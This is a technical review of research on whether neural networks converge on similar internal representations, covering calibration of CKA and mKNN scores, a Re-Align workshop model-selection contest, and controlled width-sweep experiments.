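Gröger and colleagues applied this method to the setting Huh and colleagues used, with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs). The ratio of units to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, which corresponds to CKA baselines from 0.16 to 0.89 for independent activations. They correlated each similarity measure with the language models' capability, before and after calibration.

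| Measure | Correlation with capability, before | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| mKNN, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in CKA weakened considerably, while the trend in mKNN hardly changed. Debiased CKA had already removed most of the width effect but still had a correlation of 0.65, much of which is probably due to the search over layers.

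All 204 pairs were more similar than chance on both kinds of measure. Language and vision models therefore have some global similarity, but there is little sign that it increases with capability. Gröger and colleagues also tried a version of CKA that depends almost entirely on which inputs are very close and exactly how close they are. Its ordinary scores were near 1, but for most pairs they were no higher than the scores from shuffled data. The models placed the same inputs near each other, but the distances between those inputs did not match.

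A correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one. Correlation also measures how consistent a trend is rather than how steep, which may be why Huh and colleagues saw only a very weak trend in CKA while Gröger and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 before calibration. The 204 pairs come from only 12 language models in three families, so they are far from independent. Most importantly for the dispute about capacity, more capable language models differ in training as well as size. The remaining mKNN trend therefore supports convergence with capability but cannot separate the effect of width from that of other factors that vary with it.

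### Which inputs are related, or how far apart they are

Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge on local neighbourhoods but not on global geometry. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objects that their comparison of mKNN with CKA changes two things at once. mKNN is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain why the two measures gave different results.

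The paper separates them by adding a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each network, it builds a minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length. The score is the share of links the two trees have in common. After calibration, the score rose with model capacity much as mKNN did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

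The second step keeps the same neighbours and links but gives less credit when the networks disagree on distance. After putting each network's distances on a common scale, it multiplies each shared link by

w = exp(−|log(distance in network 1 / distance in network 2)| / τ),

where a smaller τ is stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the link keeps 91% of its credit at τ = 1, 39% at τ = 0.1 and almost none at τ = 0.01. Average calibrated scores fell at nearly the same rate for both measures:

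| Strictness (τ) | Neighbours: share of original score left | Tree links: share of original score left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some fall was inevitable because the weights can only reduce a score. More informatively, scores also rose less steeply with model capacity as the distance requirement became stricter, for both neighbours and tree links. Local and global scores differed clearly only when the requirement was very strict. At τ = 0.0001, 89.7% of pairs still had significant local agreement, compared with 40.2% for the tree.

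On this evidence, the main contrast is between agreement on which inputs are related and agreement on exact distances. The claim about global structure is less secure because, as *From Plato to Aristotle* pointed out, most links that two trees share join nearest neighbours. A correlation of 0.968 is consistent with the two measures capturing largely the same thing. The finding about distances doesn't depend on the tree, since it also holds for neighbours alone.

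### A test on brain recordings

Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Brain*, found a case in which capability did not track size. They studied 14 models trained on electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp. The recordings came from six people watching the same television series. They measured capability by how well a model's activations could predict standard properties of the EEG signal, such as the power in different frequency bands.

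EEG data needed a different kind of shuffling. Successive stretches of a recording resemble each other, so they tend to be neighbours in any reasonable representation. Ordinary shuffling would destroy this similarity between successive stretches and set the baseline too low. Waehner and colleagues instead shifted one recording in time relative to the other, which preserves the similarity within each recording but breaks the correspondence between them. In one comparison between EEG and vision models, mKNN rose with the size of the EEG model, but the shifted scores rose at a similar rate. The simple baseline k / (n − 1) holds only when inputs are independent, and mKNN can also be inflated when they aren't.

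Within each model family, more capable EEG models were more similar to models from other families, on both mKNN (p = 0.003) and CKA (p = 0.007). Parameter count was not consistently related to similarity. When Waehner and colleagues compared EEG models with language models, CKA rose with capability but mKNN did not, the reverse of the pattern for language and vision models. These results are tentative because they come from 14 models, six participants and one dataset, but they suggest that the local result of Gröger and colleagues may not hold for every kind of data, and that parameter count can be a poor measure of what a model has learnt.

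### What calibration leaves open

Shuffling tests the hypothesis that two representations are unrelated, which is easy to reject for networks trained on the same task. Suppose two networks each devote half their variance to separating animals from vehicles and spread the other half evenly over 100 directions unique to that network. On 1,000 images, split equally between the two classes, their CKA is about 0.99. Shuffling breaks the match between classes, so the threshold is close to zero and the calibrated score is also about 0.99. The calibration is correct, but the networks share only the distinction between animals and vehicles. Detecting any further similarity would require a different comparison, such as shuffling images only within each class.

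Calibration also makes little difference when scores are far above chance. If a 1,024-unit layer trained from two different seeds has a CKA of 0.95 on 10,000 images, correcting for even the 0.09 baseline for independent activations lowers the score only to about 0.94. The biases matter most for weakly related models, wide layers and small samples, as in comparisons between language and vision models. They are much less likely to explain high similarity between two copies of the same network.

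A few extreme inputs can distort CKA in a way that calibration does not fix. Murphy and colleagues cite work by Davari and colleagues showing that moving the representations of a subset of inputs can change CKA almost at will without changing what the network does. A simple calculation shows how large the effect can be. If a layer's activations vary equally in ten directions, the layer and an identical copy have a CKA of 1 when both are run on 1,000 inputs. Moving the copy's representations of ten inputs together along a new direction, by ten times the typical length of an activation vector, lowers CKA to about 0.31, even though the other 99% of the representations have not moved.

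Extreme inputs can also make unrelated layers look similar. If the same ten inputs lie that far out in two otherwise unrelated layers, CKA is about 0.91. Removing the diagonal lowers it only to about 0.90, because the ten inputs still have large inner products with one another. Shuffling doesn't help, because it rarely pairs extreme inputs with each other and so gives a threshold near zero. mKNN with k = 10 would be about 0.02, barely above its baseline, because only ten of the 1,000 neighbour lists are affected much. Recomputing CKA without the most extreme inputs would show whether they caused the high score.

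## Surveys of existing models: the small convolutional networks that agree most

Thousands of trained vision models are free to download, so the easiest way to study size and similarity is to compare existing networks. In early 2026 Re-Align, a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, ran a contest based on such comparisons. In its Blue Team track, entrants had to pick the 20 most similar models from a list of 141, all from the public library timm. Their score was the average CKA over the 190 pairs of chosen models, using one preset layer per model and a fixed set of images that the organisers kept hidden. In a companion Red Team track, entrants had to find images on which models disagree. Re-Align received seven submissions, which included 81 attempts at the Blue Team task.

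### How the winners searched

There are about 10²⁴ ways to choose 20 models from 141, far too many to try. *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph*, the winning entry, treats each model as a point and the CKA of each pair as the strength of the link between them. The task is then to find the 20 points with the greatest total link strength. Computer scientists call this the densest k-subgraph problem and know of no fast method that always finds the best answer, so the winners combined several approximate ones:

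1. They ran 5,000 images of their own through 138 of the models and computed CKA for every pair. They did this at two resolutions, which gave them two proxies for the hidden score.
2. They built starting sets, for example by taking the most similar pair and repeatedly adding the model that raised the total most.
3. They swapped one model at a time for one outside the set and kept the swaps that helped.
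4. They tried two million more swaps with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse set in order to escape a dead end.

The winners had expected vision transformers to agree most. One reason was that self-attention, which combines information from across an image, produces similar representations from layer to layer within a transformer. But two transformers could each have similar layers and still differ from one another. The winners also relied on *The Triangle of Similarity* (Sirikova and Chan, 2026), which found that transformers form a tight cluster and convolutional networks a looser one. That comparison included only two convolutional designs, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Some versions had different training data and some had random weights, which alone could explain the looser cluster.

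The winners' best transformer-only set scored 0.49 and 0.39 on the two proxies, and they never submitted it. When they no longer restricted the search to transformers, it selected mostly small convolutional networks. This set scored 0.68 and 0.65 on the proxies and 0.7587 in the official evaluation, compared with 0.5557 for the leaderboard's baseline entry. The lead was narrow, with the runner-up at 0.7508 and the tenth-placed attempt at 0.7497.

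The winners took this as evidence for the capacity-limit explanation and cited block structure in large networks as further support. Their later workshop abstract, *Dogs aren’t Cars*, is about "capacity-forced convergence". It describes the most similar models as "the lowest-capacity models in the pool" and presents the result as evidence against explanations based on architecture.

### How small the winning models are

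The winning set can be checked against published model sizes. Most of the figures below come from deepghs, a collection of exported timm models. Its parameter counts for LCNet, HardCoRe-NAS and the Ghost networks leave out the final classifier, so the table adds the missing 1.28 million parameters. This gives 1.9 million for LCNet, which matches PaddleClas' *ImageNet Model zoo overview*.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Width before the classifier |
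|---|---|---|
| LCNet-0.5 | 1.9 | 1,280 |
| RepGhostNet-0.5 | 2.3 | 1,280 |
| RegNetX-002 | 2.7 | 368 |
| SE-MNASNet-0.75 | 2.9 | 1,280 |
| RegNetY-002 | 3.1 | 368 |
| EfficientViT-B0 | 3.4 | 1,280 |
| InceptionNeXt-Atto | 4.2 | 960 |
| GhostNet-1.0 | 5.2 | 1,280 |
| MobileOne-S0 | 5.2 | 1,024 |
| HardCoRe-NAS-A | 5.3 | 1,280 |
| HGNetV2-B0 | 6.0 | 2,048 |
| GhostNetV2-1.0 | 6.2 | 1,280 |
| DenseNet-121 | 7.9 | 1,024 |
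| DenseNetBlur-121d | 7.9 | 1,024 |
| RepVGG-A0 | 9.1 | 1,280 |
| SKResNet-18 | 12.0 | 512 |
| ResNetBlur-50 | 25.6 | 2,048 |
| ECA-ResNet-Light | 30.2 | 2,048 |
| DLA-102 | 33.3 | 1,024 |
| VGG-11 | 132.9 | 512 |

"Lightweight" fairly describes most of the set, since 15 of the 20 models have fewer than 10 million parameters and the median is just under 6 million. "Lowest-capacity" does not accurately describe the whole set, because the other five models have 12 to 133 million parameters and 85 of the 190 pairs include at least one of them. The search could have replaced these five with smaller models if that had raised the proxy score. At least one smaller model was available, since another entrant's set included RepViT-M0.9, which has about 5 million parameters.

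VGG-11 is less of an exception than its total size suggests. About 124 million of its parameters are in fully connected layers near the output, and only about 9 million are in its convolutional layers. If the organisers' preset layer comes before the fully connected ones, the contest compared a part of VGG-11 that is about as small as RepVGG-A0. This argument does not apply to DLA-102 or the two larger ResNets.

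The winning models compare differently with transformers on width than on parameter count. ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, has about 86 million parameters but a width of 768. Sixteen of the winning models are wider than that just before the classifier, although the preset layer may be narrower in some of them. If capacity means width at the compared layer, much of the winning set has more capacity than a typical transformer.

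The width bias in ordinary CKA probably helped the winners, but not by enough to explain the result. With 5,000 images and independent activations, the null baseline is 0.20 for layers of 1,280 units and 0.13 for layers of 768. The difference of 0.07 is well below the gaps of 0.18 and 0.26 between the small convolutional networks and the transformers on the winners' proxies. The bias might matter more in the official score if the hidden set contains fewer images. A smaller hidden set could also explain why the official score was about 1.17 times the second proxy, though the winners attribute the difference to noise from their proxy images.

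### Larger networks and transformers in the same contest

If limited capacity were the main cause of the high score, sets of larger networks should score much lower. The winners also submitted a set of larger convolutional networks from the ResNet family. It scored higher than the small networks on the first proxy (0.70 against 0.68) and lower on the second (0.63 against 0.65). Its official score was 0.7363, about nine tenths of the way from the baseline to the winning score.

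A second team submitted four sets, which it describes in *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment* (2026). Its best set consists mostly of convolutional networks of the ResNet, DenseNet and DarkNet types. Several of these networks blur their internal images slightly to avoid distortion when shrinking them. The set's median model has about 21 million parameters, nearly four times the median in the winning set.

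| Set of 20 models | Official mean CKA |
|---|---|
| Small convolutional networks (winning set) | 0.7587 |
| Larger ResNet-type networks (same team) | 0.7363 |
| Blurred convolutional networks and hybrids (second team) | 0.7294 |
| Transformers only (second team) | 0.70 |
| Transformers and attention hybrids (second team) | 0.69 |
| Mixed convolutional networks and transformers (second team) | 0.68 |
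| Baseline | 0.5557 |

The small networks scored highest, which is some evidence for the capacity-limit explanation, but their advantage over larger convolutional networks is only 0.02 to 0.03. Four models appear in both the winning set and the second team's best set, including ResNetBlur-50 and ECA-ResNet-Light. These two have 26 and 30 million parameters, and on the second team's proxy images they were among the three models that contributed most to the agreement within its set, so networks of that size can evidently be very similar to others.

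The transformer result is also less dramatic than the winners' proxies suggested. Scaling those proxies up by the factor of 1.17 would predict an official score between 0.46 and 0.58 for their transformer-only set, but the second team's transformer-only set scored 0.70. The two sets may have contained different models, so the winners' set might not have scored as high. Still, some 20 transformers in the pool agree nearly as well as the best convolutional networks, and the true gap may be closer to 0.06 than to 0.2.

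Proxies can be especially misleading for transformers. The second team's transformer-only set scored 0.59 on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny images in 100 classes, which the team enlarged. The team suggests that enlarging the images disrupts the patches into which transformers divide them. Sampling error was also considerable, because the team used only 500 images per proxy. Its set of transformers and hybrids scored 0.7612 on CIFAR-100 and its best set scored 0.7613, but their official scores differed by about 0.04.

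### Architectural homogeneity as a rival explanation

The second team instead argues from its results that networks agree when they share an architecture, because similar built-in biases lead to similar representations. Its mixed set scored 0.96 on Imagenette, an easy ten-class subset of ImageNet, but its official score was only 0.68. The team interprets this gap to mean that convolutional networks and transformers agree about ten obviously different categories but diverge on finer distinctions, where convolutional networks rely more on texture and transformers more on overall shape.

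The evidence for this is weak. The transformer-only set beat the mixed set by about 0.02, but there was only one set of each kind and the scores are given to two decimal places. The team's best set is also not very uniform, since seven of its 20 models combine convolution with attention or a related operation. The winning set, which scored higher, includes VGG, DenseNet, RegNet and several families of mobile networks.

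Under a broader definition of architecture, though, the winning set is homogeneous. All 20 models rely mainly on convolution, although EfficientViT-B0 adds some attention. The winning score therefore fits both explanations, and the abstract's argument against architecture is too strong. Testing small transformers would be more informative. The capacity-limit explanation predicts that they will be very similar to one another and fairly similar to small convolutional networks, whereas the homogeneity explanation predicts that they will resemble large transformers more.

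The pool may not contain enough small transformers for this. According to the second team, the compared layers have 256 to 3,072 units. That would exclude the smallest standard vision transformers, such as ViT-Tiny, whose layers have 192 units.

### Why size is hard to isolate in a pool of existing models

Nobody in this contest varied capacity while holding everything else fixed. The networks came from different research groups, and the small ones differ from the large ones in much besides size. Those other differences can make small models look more similar even if size has no effect. Suppose that two convolutional networks always have a CKA of 0.7, two transformers 0.5, and a mixed pair 0.4, regardless of size. If 80% of small models and 40% of large ones are convolutional, pairs of small models will average 0.60 and pairs of large ones 0.48.

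*Training* also varies with size. Many of timm's large transformers first learnt from bigger image collections or by filling in missing parts of images, while nearly all its small convolutional networks learnt to classify ImageNet. Some small networks also learnt by imitating a larger one (distillation). All the versions of HGNetV2-B0 that deepghs lists are labelled as distilled. Two small networks that imitate the same large network, or similar ones, could end up alike for reasons unrelated to their capacity.

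Accuracy varies too. PaddleClas reports that LCNet-0.5 classifies 63.1% of ImageNet test images correctly without distillation, while Hugging Face's timm documentation gives 82.2% for EfficientNet-B3, which has 12 million parameters. LCNet's result fits neither explanation well. It gets more than a third of the images wrong, so it has too little room for the task, whereas the capacity-limit explanation supposes that it has just enough. LCNet is also in the set of networks that agree most, although the capacity hypothesis of Huh and colleagues suggests that networks this inaccurate should fail in different ways. Weak networks may make different errors on hard images but share the broad categories to which CKA gives most weight.

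Another problem is that the search looks for the 20 most similar models, not the typical similarity of models of a given size. A category with more models contains more possible sets of 20. There are about 4 × 10¹⁵ ways to choose 20 models from 60, but only about 3 × 10⁷ ways to choose 20 from 30. If small convolutional networks are common in the pool, the search could select a set of them even if the average pair is no more similar than an average pair of large ones.

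A pool of existing models can still be useful. The 138 models that the winners ran vary widely in how similar they are to one another. *Maximally Disagreeing Images* (2026), another entry to the challenge, found 20 models in the pool with an average debiased CKA of only 0.087, so whatever makes the winning models similar is not common to all ImageNet classifiers.

### What a reanalysis of the pool could settle

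The winners' table of pairwise scores contains much more information than their final selection. Someone could use all 9,453 pairs of the 138 models to estimate the effect of size while adjusting for other differences, for example with the regression

CKAᵢⱼ = a + b(log sᵢ + log sⱼ) + c(qᵢ + qⱼ) + f·Fᵢⱼ + error.

Here sᵢ is the size of model i, qᵢ is its accuracy, and Fᵢⱼ is 1 if models i and j belong to the same architectural family and 0 otherwise. The capacity-limit explanation predicts a negative b, meaning that larger models are less similar. The homogeneity explanation predicts a large positive f and a b near zero. The universal-features explanation predicts that b is zero or positive.

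Some details would matter a lot:

- *The definition of size.* The analysis should try parameter count, width and effective dimension. An effect that appears with only one of them would need a narrower explanation than "capacity".
- *The role of accuracy.* Larger models are more accurate partly because they are larger, so adjusting for accuracy may remove some of the effect of size. Results with and without the adjustment would answer different questions.
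- *The number of independent observations.* Each model appears in 137 pairs, so the effective sample is much closer to 138 than to 9,453. Shuffling the sizes among models of the same family and repeating the regression would show how large b could be by chance.
- *The similarity score.* Calibrated scores would prevent differences in width from creating a trend on their own.

The winners' Red Team entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* (2026), already takes a small step in this direction by plotting the CKA of pairs of the 138 models within and between families, though not by size.

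An even simpler comparison would use models outside the pool. RegNetX and RegNetY are closely related convolutional designs, and timm has 12 sizes of each from the same original codebase. deepghs lists RegNetX models from 2.7 to 107.6 million parameters and from 368 to 2,520 units wide. Comparing each RegNetX with the RegNetY of the corresponding size would give 12 scores, with much less variation in design and training than in the contest pool. If the scores fell steadily as size increased, that would be better evidence for capacity limits than the winning set is. If they stayed flat, that would suggest the small networks won mainly for other reasons. However, depth also grows with size in both families, and a comparison with only one copy of each model could not measure variation between seeds.

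### Surveys that hold more fixed

Some surveys avoid part of the confounding by restricting which models they include. Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Measures*, compared 35 vision models that all learnt from the same ImageNet training set. They asked how well various similarity measures separate architectural families, using

d′ = (mean similarity within families − mean similarity between families) / typical spread.

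The best measure was representational similarity analysis, which, like CKA, compares tables of how alike the inputs are. It reached a d′ of 3.95, meaning that pairs from the same family were on average nearly four standard deviations more similar than pairs from different ones. Each of the main supervised families contained networks of several sizes, such as ResNets from 18 to 152 layers and both small and large transformers, so size differences evidently didn't hide the effect of family. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) similarly varies architecture and training objective while keeping the data the same.

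These results support the second team's emphasis on architecture, but they don't show which family's models are most alike. The winners cited Wu and colleagues when they predicted that transformers would form the tightest cluster. That doesn't follow from a high d′, because a family can be clearly separate from the others even if its own models vary a lot. Training methods also differ between the families, so architecture may not explain all of the separation. Broader surveys have this problem on a larger scale, including *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, which sorts 64 vision models by objective, data, architecture and size.

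The clearest survey evidence against capacity limits comes from language models. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares three model families. Pythia uses attention, while Mamba and RWKV-4 process text through a running memory. All three learnt from the same text, divided into the same word fragments, and the models have between 70 million and 3 billion parameters. Similarity between families, measured by mKNN on 1,024 snippets of text, rose with size. The rank correlations between size and similarity were 0.57, 0.87 and 0.51 for the three pairs of families. The highest mKNN scores exceeded 0.7, compared with a chance level of about 0.01.

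Neither differences in training data nor a shared architecture can explain this trend. But the paper takes the highest score over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models, and the numbers of comparisons (30, 24 and 20) imply only 15 models in total. Larger models also predict text better, so size and competence again increase together. All of these models may be small relative to their training text, in which case the capacity-limit explanation wouldn't yet predict a fall in similarity.

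Models can have high mKNN similarity and still differ greatly in an important ability. In the paper's test, models with about 2.8 billion parameters had to retrieve one of 16 facts placed early in a long passage. Pythia succeeded 34.5% of the time, Mamba 5% and RWKV-4 never.

The strength of such a trend also depends on how strict the measure is. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* compared language and vision models and found that the average correlation between language-model capacity and neighbour agreement fell from 0.74 to 0.29 under the strictest distance requirement.

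Architecture can produce similarity even without training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems and found an average CKA of 0.86 between untrained versions and 0.61 between trained ones. Width may have inflated the untrained score, since unrelated representations with 4,096 independent units would score about 0.84 on 800 inputs. But the overlap in nearest neighbours, a measure without this bias, was also higher before training (0.59 against 0.44). The paper concludes that much of the observed similarity is architectural. That may be right, but training could also have replaced the initial similarity with a learnt one, so subtracting one score from the other would not show how much the models learnt in common. Comparing untrained copies of the contest models would at least show whether small convolutional networks start out unusually alike.

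In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) tested two possible causes of similarity experimentally. They trained pairs of networks of the same design while varying how much of their data or task they shared, using ten pairs of image classifiers and six pairs of small language models per condition. Pairs with more overlap in either data or task generally had more similar representations, and overlap in both had the strongest effect. Since the design of the networks stayed the same, capacity alone cannot explain these differences.

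One of their experiments used the same images of coloured shapes and digits throughout and changed only the labels. At the lowest overlap, one network learnt to name 8 shapes and the other 10 digits. At the highest, both learnt all 800 combinations of shape, digit and colour. This design neatly separates task from data, but the tasks become harder as they become more alike. Under both explanations, a harder task can increase similarity at the same width, so some of the rise in similarity may come from difficulty. It would have been useful to compare two networks that both learnt only the 8 shapes, because they would share a task without the extra difficulty.

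## Controlled experiments on width

A width sweep avoids most of the problems with surveys of existing models, because its networks are meant to differ only in width and seed. The best-known sweeps date from 2018 to 2020 and used CIFAR-10 image classifiers that are tiny by current standards. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio found that wider networks learn more similar representations. Kornblith and colleagues found the same with CKA. Nguyen and colleagues then reported that some layers of their widest networks differ sharply between seeds.

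| | Morcos and colleagues | Kornblith and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
| Network | 11 convolutional layers | 8 convolutional layers | ResNets with 14 to 38 layers |
| Widths | 0.25 to 7 times the default | Same number of channels in every layer, varied between networks | 1, 2, 4, 8 and 10 times the default |
| Seeds per width | 5 | 10 | 10 |
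| Measure | Weighted canonical correlation, final layer | Ordinary CKA, layer by layer | Debiased CKA, layer by layer |
| Effect of width | More similar | More similar, with CKA approaching 1 | Much less similar in one block of layers |

### Canonical correlations between wide networks

Canonical correlation analysis looks for one direction in each of two layers such that the activations along them correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair of directions, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. Let ρᵢ be the correlation of pair i. Morcos and colleagues give each pair a weight αᵢ, which is larger if its direction accounts for more of the layer's activations, and define the distance between two layers as

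d = 1 − Σᵢ αᵢ ρᵢ, where the weights add up to 1.

The final convolutional layer had 128 channels in the narrowest networks and 3,584 in the widest. Every comparison used a random 128 channels, so extra width could not raise the similarity score by chance. If anything, this sampling should make wide networks look less similar, since 128 channels are the whole of the narrowest layer but under 4% of the widest. The wide networks still scored as much more similar.

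This is stronger evidence against private features than a rise in CKA would be, because weighted canonical correlation gives weak directions more weight than CKA does. The two networks discussed earlier, with ten shared directions and 100 weak private ones each, had a CKA of 0.91, but their weighted canonical correlation is only about 0.24 if each direction is spread evenly over the units and chance correlations are ignored. If extra width had filled the final layer with private features, even weak ones, the score should have fallen. However, the task constrains a network most in the final layer, so the middle layers might behave differently.

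The widest networks are unlikely to have been too narrow, since their last two convolutional layers alone have about 230 million weights for 50,000 training images. This weakens the possible objection that all these networks lacked capacity and that similarity would fall at greater widths. The narrow networks were less accurate, and across pairs of networks the correlation between test accuracy and distance was −0.96. This fits the capacity hypothesis of Huh and colleagues, in which small networks fall short of the best solution in different ways.

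Morcos and colleagues also trained five networks on the true CIFAR-10 labels and five on a fixed random shuffle, which a network can only memorise. Both groups reached almost zero training loss. The early layers were equally similar in both groups, but the later layers were much more similar among the networks trained on true labels. Two networks trained on shuffled labels were no more similar to each other than to a network trained on true labels.

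Memorising random labels presumably takes more capacity than learning real categories, so a simple version of the capacity-limit explanation predicts that memorising networks will have more similar representations. Their representations are less similar, which suggests that networks converge because real labels have a structure they can all learn. The test isn't clean, though, because there may be many equally good ways to memorise random labels, and networks could then form different representations however much capacity the task uses.

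### Could chance explain the rise in CKA?

In the sweep by Kornblith and colleagues, CKA between networks trained from different seeds approached 1 as width increased, and it levelled off at smaller widths in early layers than in later ones. Networks also became more similar to the widest network as they got wider, though they were generally most similar to others of the same width.

Kornblith and colleagues used ordinary CKA. For n inputs and a layer of effective dimension D, its null baseline is about D / (n + D). *From Plato to Aristotle* recently tested a baseline of this kind on language and vision models, and the baseline's predictions were typically within 0.1% of the scores from shuffled data.

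With the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the bias is small in the layer just before the output, which has one unit per channel. Even if all its units were independent, the baseline would be 0.006 for 64 channels and 0.09 for 1,024. If the true CKA were 0.80 at every width, raising the measured score to 0.98 by chance would require a baseline of 0.9, and therefore an effective dimension of 90,000.

The early layers are a harder case. They produce a value for each channel at each of 32 × 32 positions, so 256 channels make 262,144 units if every position counts as a unit. The baseline for that many independent units would be 0.96. Chance would also make similarity level off at fewer channels in early layers, a pattern Kornblith and colleagues observed, because these layers have the most positions per channel.

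But neighbouring positions in an image look alike, so the effective dimension must be far below the number of units. A large chance effect would probably also have raised the CKA between trained and untrained networks, which was low. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain most of the rise, although it may have contributed in the early layers of the widest networks. Computing debiased CKA on the same networks would show how much of the rise is due to chance.

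### Which directions the networks share

A high CKA doesn't show how many directions two networks share, so Kornblith and colleagues examined the components separately. They multiplied each principal component's pattern across the inputs in network A by network B's Gram matrix. If B has the same component, this only scales the pattern. In the toy example with four inputs, B's matrix multiplies A's animal–vehicle pattern by 32 and reduces its small–large pattern to zero.

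In real CIFAR-10 networks with different seeds, the strong components matched and the weak ones did not. The networks shared about ten dimensions in the 64-unit layer before the output, which matches the number of classes. This fits the capacity-limit explanation, under which networks with spare capacity should share the dimensions the task requires and differ in the rest.

Kornblith and colleagues did this analysis at only one network size and did not count the shared dimensions as width grew. That count would have been more informative than the CKA curve, because CKA can rise with width even while the share of variance unique to each network grows. If that had happened here, the weighted correlations that Morcos and colleagues measured should have fallen, at least if the two kinds of network behave alike.

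### Block structure in the widest networks

Nguyen and colleagues used debiased CKA, which removes the chance effect of width. In narrow ResNets, comparing two networks trained from different seeds gave almost the same pattern of similarities between layers as comparing a network with itself. Much wider or deeper ResNets developed block structure, and only their layers outside the block remained fairly similar between seeds. On CIFAR-10, 38-layer ResNets had no block structure at twice the default width but had it at ten times the default.

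When they trained the same architectures on less data, block structure also appeared in narrower networks. On CIFAR-100, which has as many training images as CIFAR-10 but ten times as many classes, networks of the default width had to be deeper to develop it. Both results suggest that the cause is capacity relative to the dataset, because the same network can develop block structure on a small dataset but not on a large one.

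The block contributes little to performance. Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and accuracy barely improved from the start of the block to the end. They could also delete some of the block's layers with little loss of accuracy. The overall accuracy of 14-layer ResNets still rose from 92.0% to 96.0% as their width increased tenfold.

In a follow-up, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) traced the block to a small group of test images that produce far larger activations than the rest and so dominate the first principal component. In one 164-layer network these images all had blue backgrounds, while in another with the same design and a different seed they had white ones. Plain blue images strongly activated the first network and plain white images the second, which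 confirmed that the background was responsible. The same effect occurred in wide networks.

Leaving out the 10% most dominant images when computing CKA removed the block structure in all three networks tested. In one of them, leaving out 1% was enough.

This partly supports the capacity-limit explanation, because networks that are large relative to their data develop a block structure that differs between seeds, and smaller ones don't. But the explanation also predicts that spare capacity fills up with many private features, and block structure is mostly a single strong component. Background colour is a real property of the images, and both networks could well represent blue and white backgrounds but each greatly amplify a different one, which would be enough to lower CKA sharply.

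High capacity alone also doesn't produce the block. Nguyen and colleagues removed it, with no loss of accuracy, by penalising any first component that held more than 20% of a layer's variance. Randomly changing the training images' colours reduced it, as did starting from a network trained on other data. Methods that weakened the first component also made networks trained from different seeds more similar, without changing the networks' size. How much these networks differ at a given width therefore depends on the training method.

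Kornblith and colleagues did not see a similar fall in their own wide networks, possibly because those networks had only eight convolutional layers. Training settings may be another reason. Comparing seeds at every width, with the dominant images left out, would show whether the two sweeps really conflict.

### Keeping feature learning comparable across widths

Changing the width can also change how a network learns. Its output is a sum over the units in the last hidden layer, so with more units, each one needs to change less to produce the same change in output. In a very wide network, the features may hardly change from their random initial values. Two such networks could then look alike because neither has learnt much, an effect that infinite-width theory makes precise.

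Maximal update parameterisation, or muP, prevents this by rescaling the output and the learning rate. Let N be the width, hᵢ the input to unit i, φ the unit's nonlinear response, and wᵢ its outgoing weight. A standard version of the output is

f = (1/√N) Σᵢ wᵢ φ(hᵢ).

If the learning rate is chosen so that f changes at the same speed at every width, each hᵢ changes at a rate proportional to 1/√N. Making the network 16 times as wide slows feature learning to a quarter. muP instead uses

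f = (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ φ(hᵢ)

and raises the learning rate in proportion to N. Each hᵢ then changes at about the same rate whatever the width.

The early sweeps lacked this safeguard. Morcos and colleagues used one default learning rate for all their CIFAR-10 networks unless they noted otherwise. In a separate experiment, they trained 200 networks of the same size at various learning rates, and the representations fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rate. If the same learning rate affects wide and narrow networks differently, it could account for part of their width trend.

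Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, trained networks of many widths with muP. They compared losses, individual predictions, distributions of activations and Gram matrices, and the attention patterns of transformers. All of these stabilized as width grew, and narrower networks steadily approached the widest one. The width needed for this depended on the task.

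| Training data | Network | Width needed for near-consistent results | Training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | ResNet-18 | 128 | One pass |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | About 512 | Four passes, with heavily varied images |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia articles) | Four-layer transformer | About 4,000 | One pass |

These results favour universal features over capacity limits. On an easy task, a network of width 512 has far more spare capacity than one of width 128, yet their Gram matrices look almost the same. Harder tasks need more width before the results stop changing, which is consistent with the capacity hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. But the main Gram-matrix comparison averaged over eight seeds at each width, which removes much of the difference between seeds, so it is weaker evidence that any two individual networks are similar. Vyas and colleagues did measure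 how much predictions varied between seeds, and found that this variation shrank in inverse proportion to width.

They also tested whether narrow networks are just noisier versions of wide ones. If so, averaging the outputs of many narrow networks should match one wide network, but most of the gap remained after averaging. The narrow networks therefore differed from the wide one in largely the same way, at least in their outputs. This complicates the claim by Huh and colleagues that small models each learn a different approximation, although networks with similar errors could still have different representations.

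The consistency weakened when networks saw the same data many times. On a subset of 200,000 images, training losses still differed between widths at the largest sizes tested, though test performance converged. When Vyas and colleagues randomised half the labels in a smaller subset, variation between seeds became much larger. This happened in networks with high capacity relative to their data, as block structure does. Networks that repeatedly fit a small or noisy dataset may therefore diverge as they get wider, even if networks trained on plentiful data converge.

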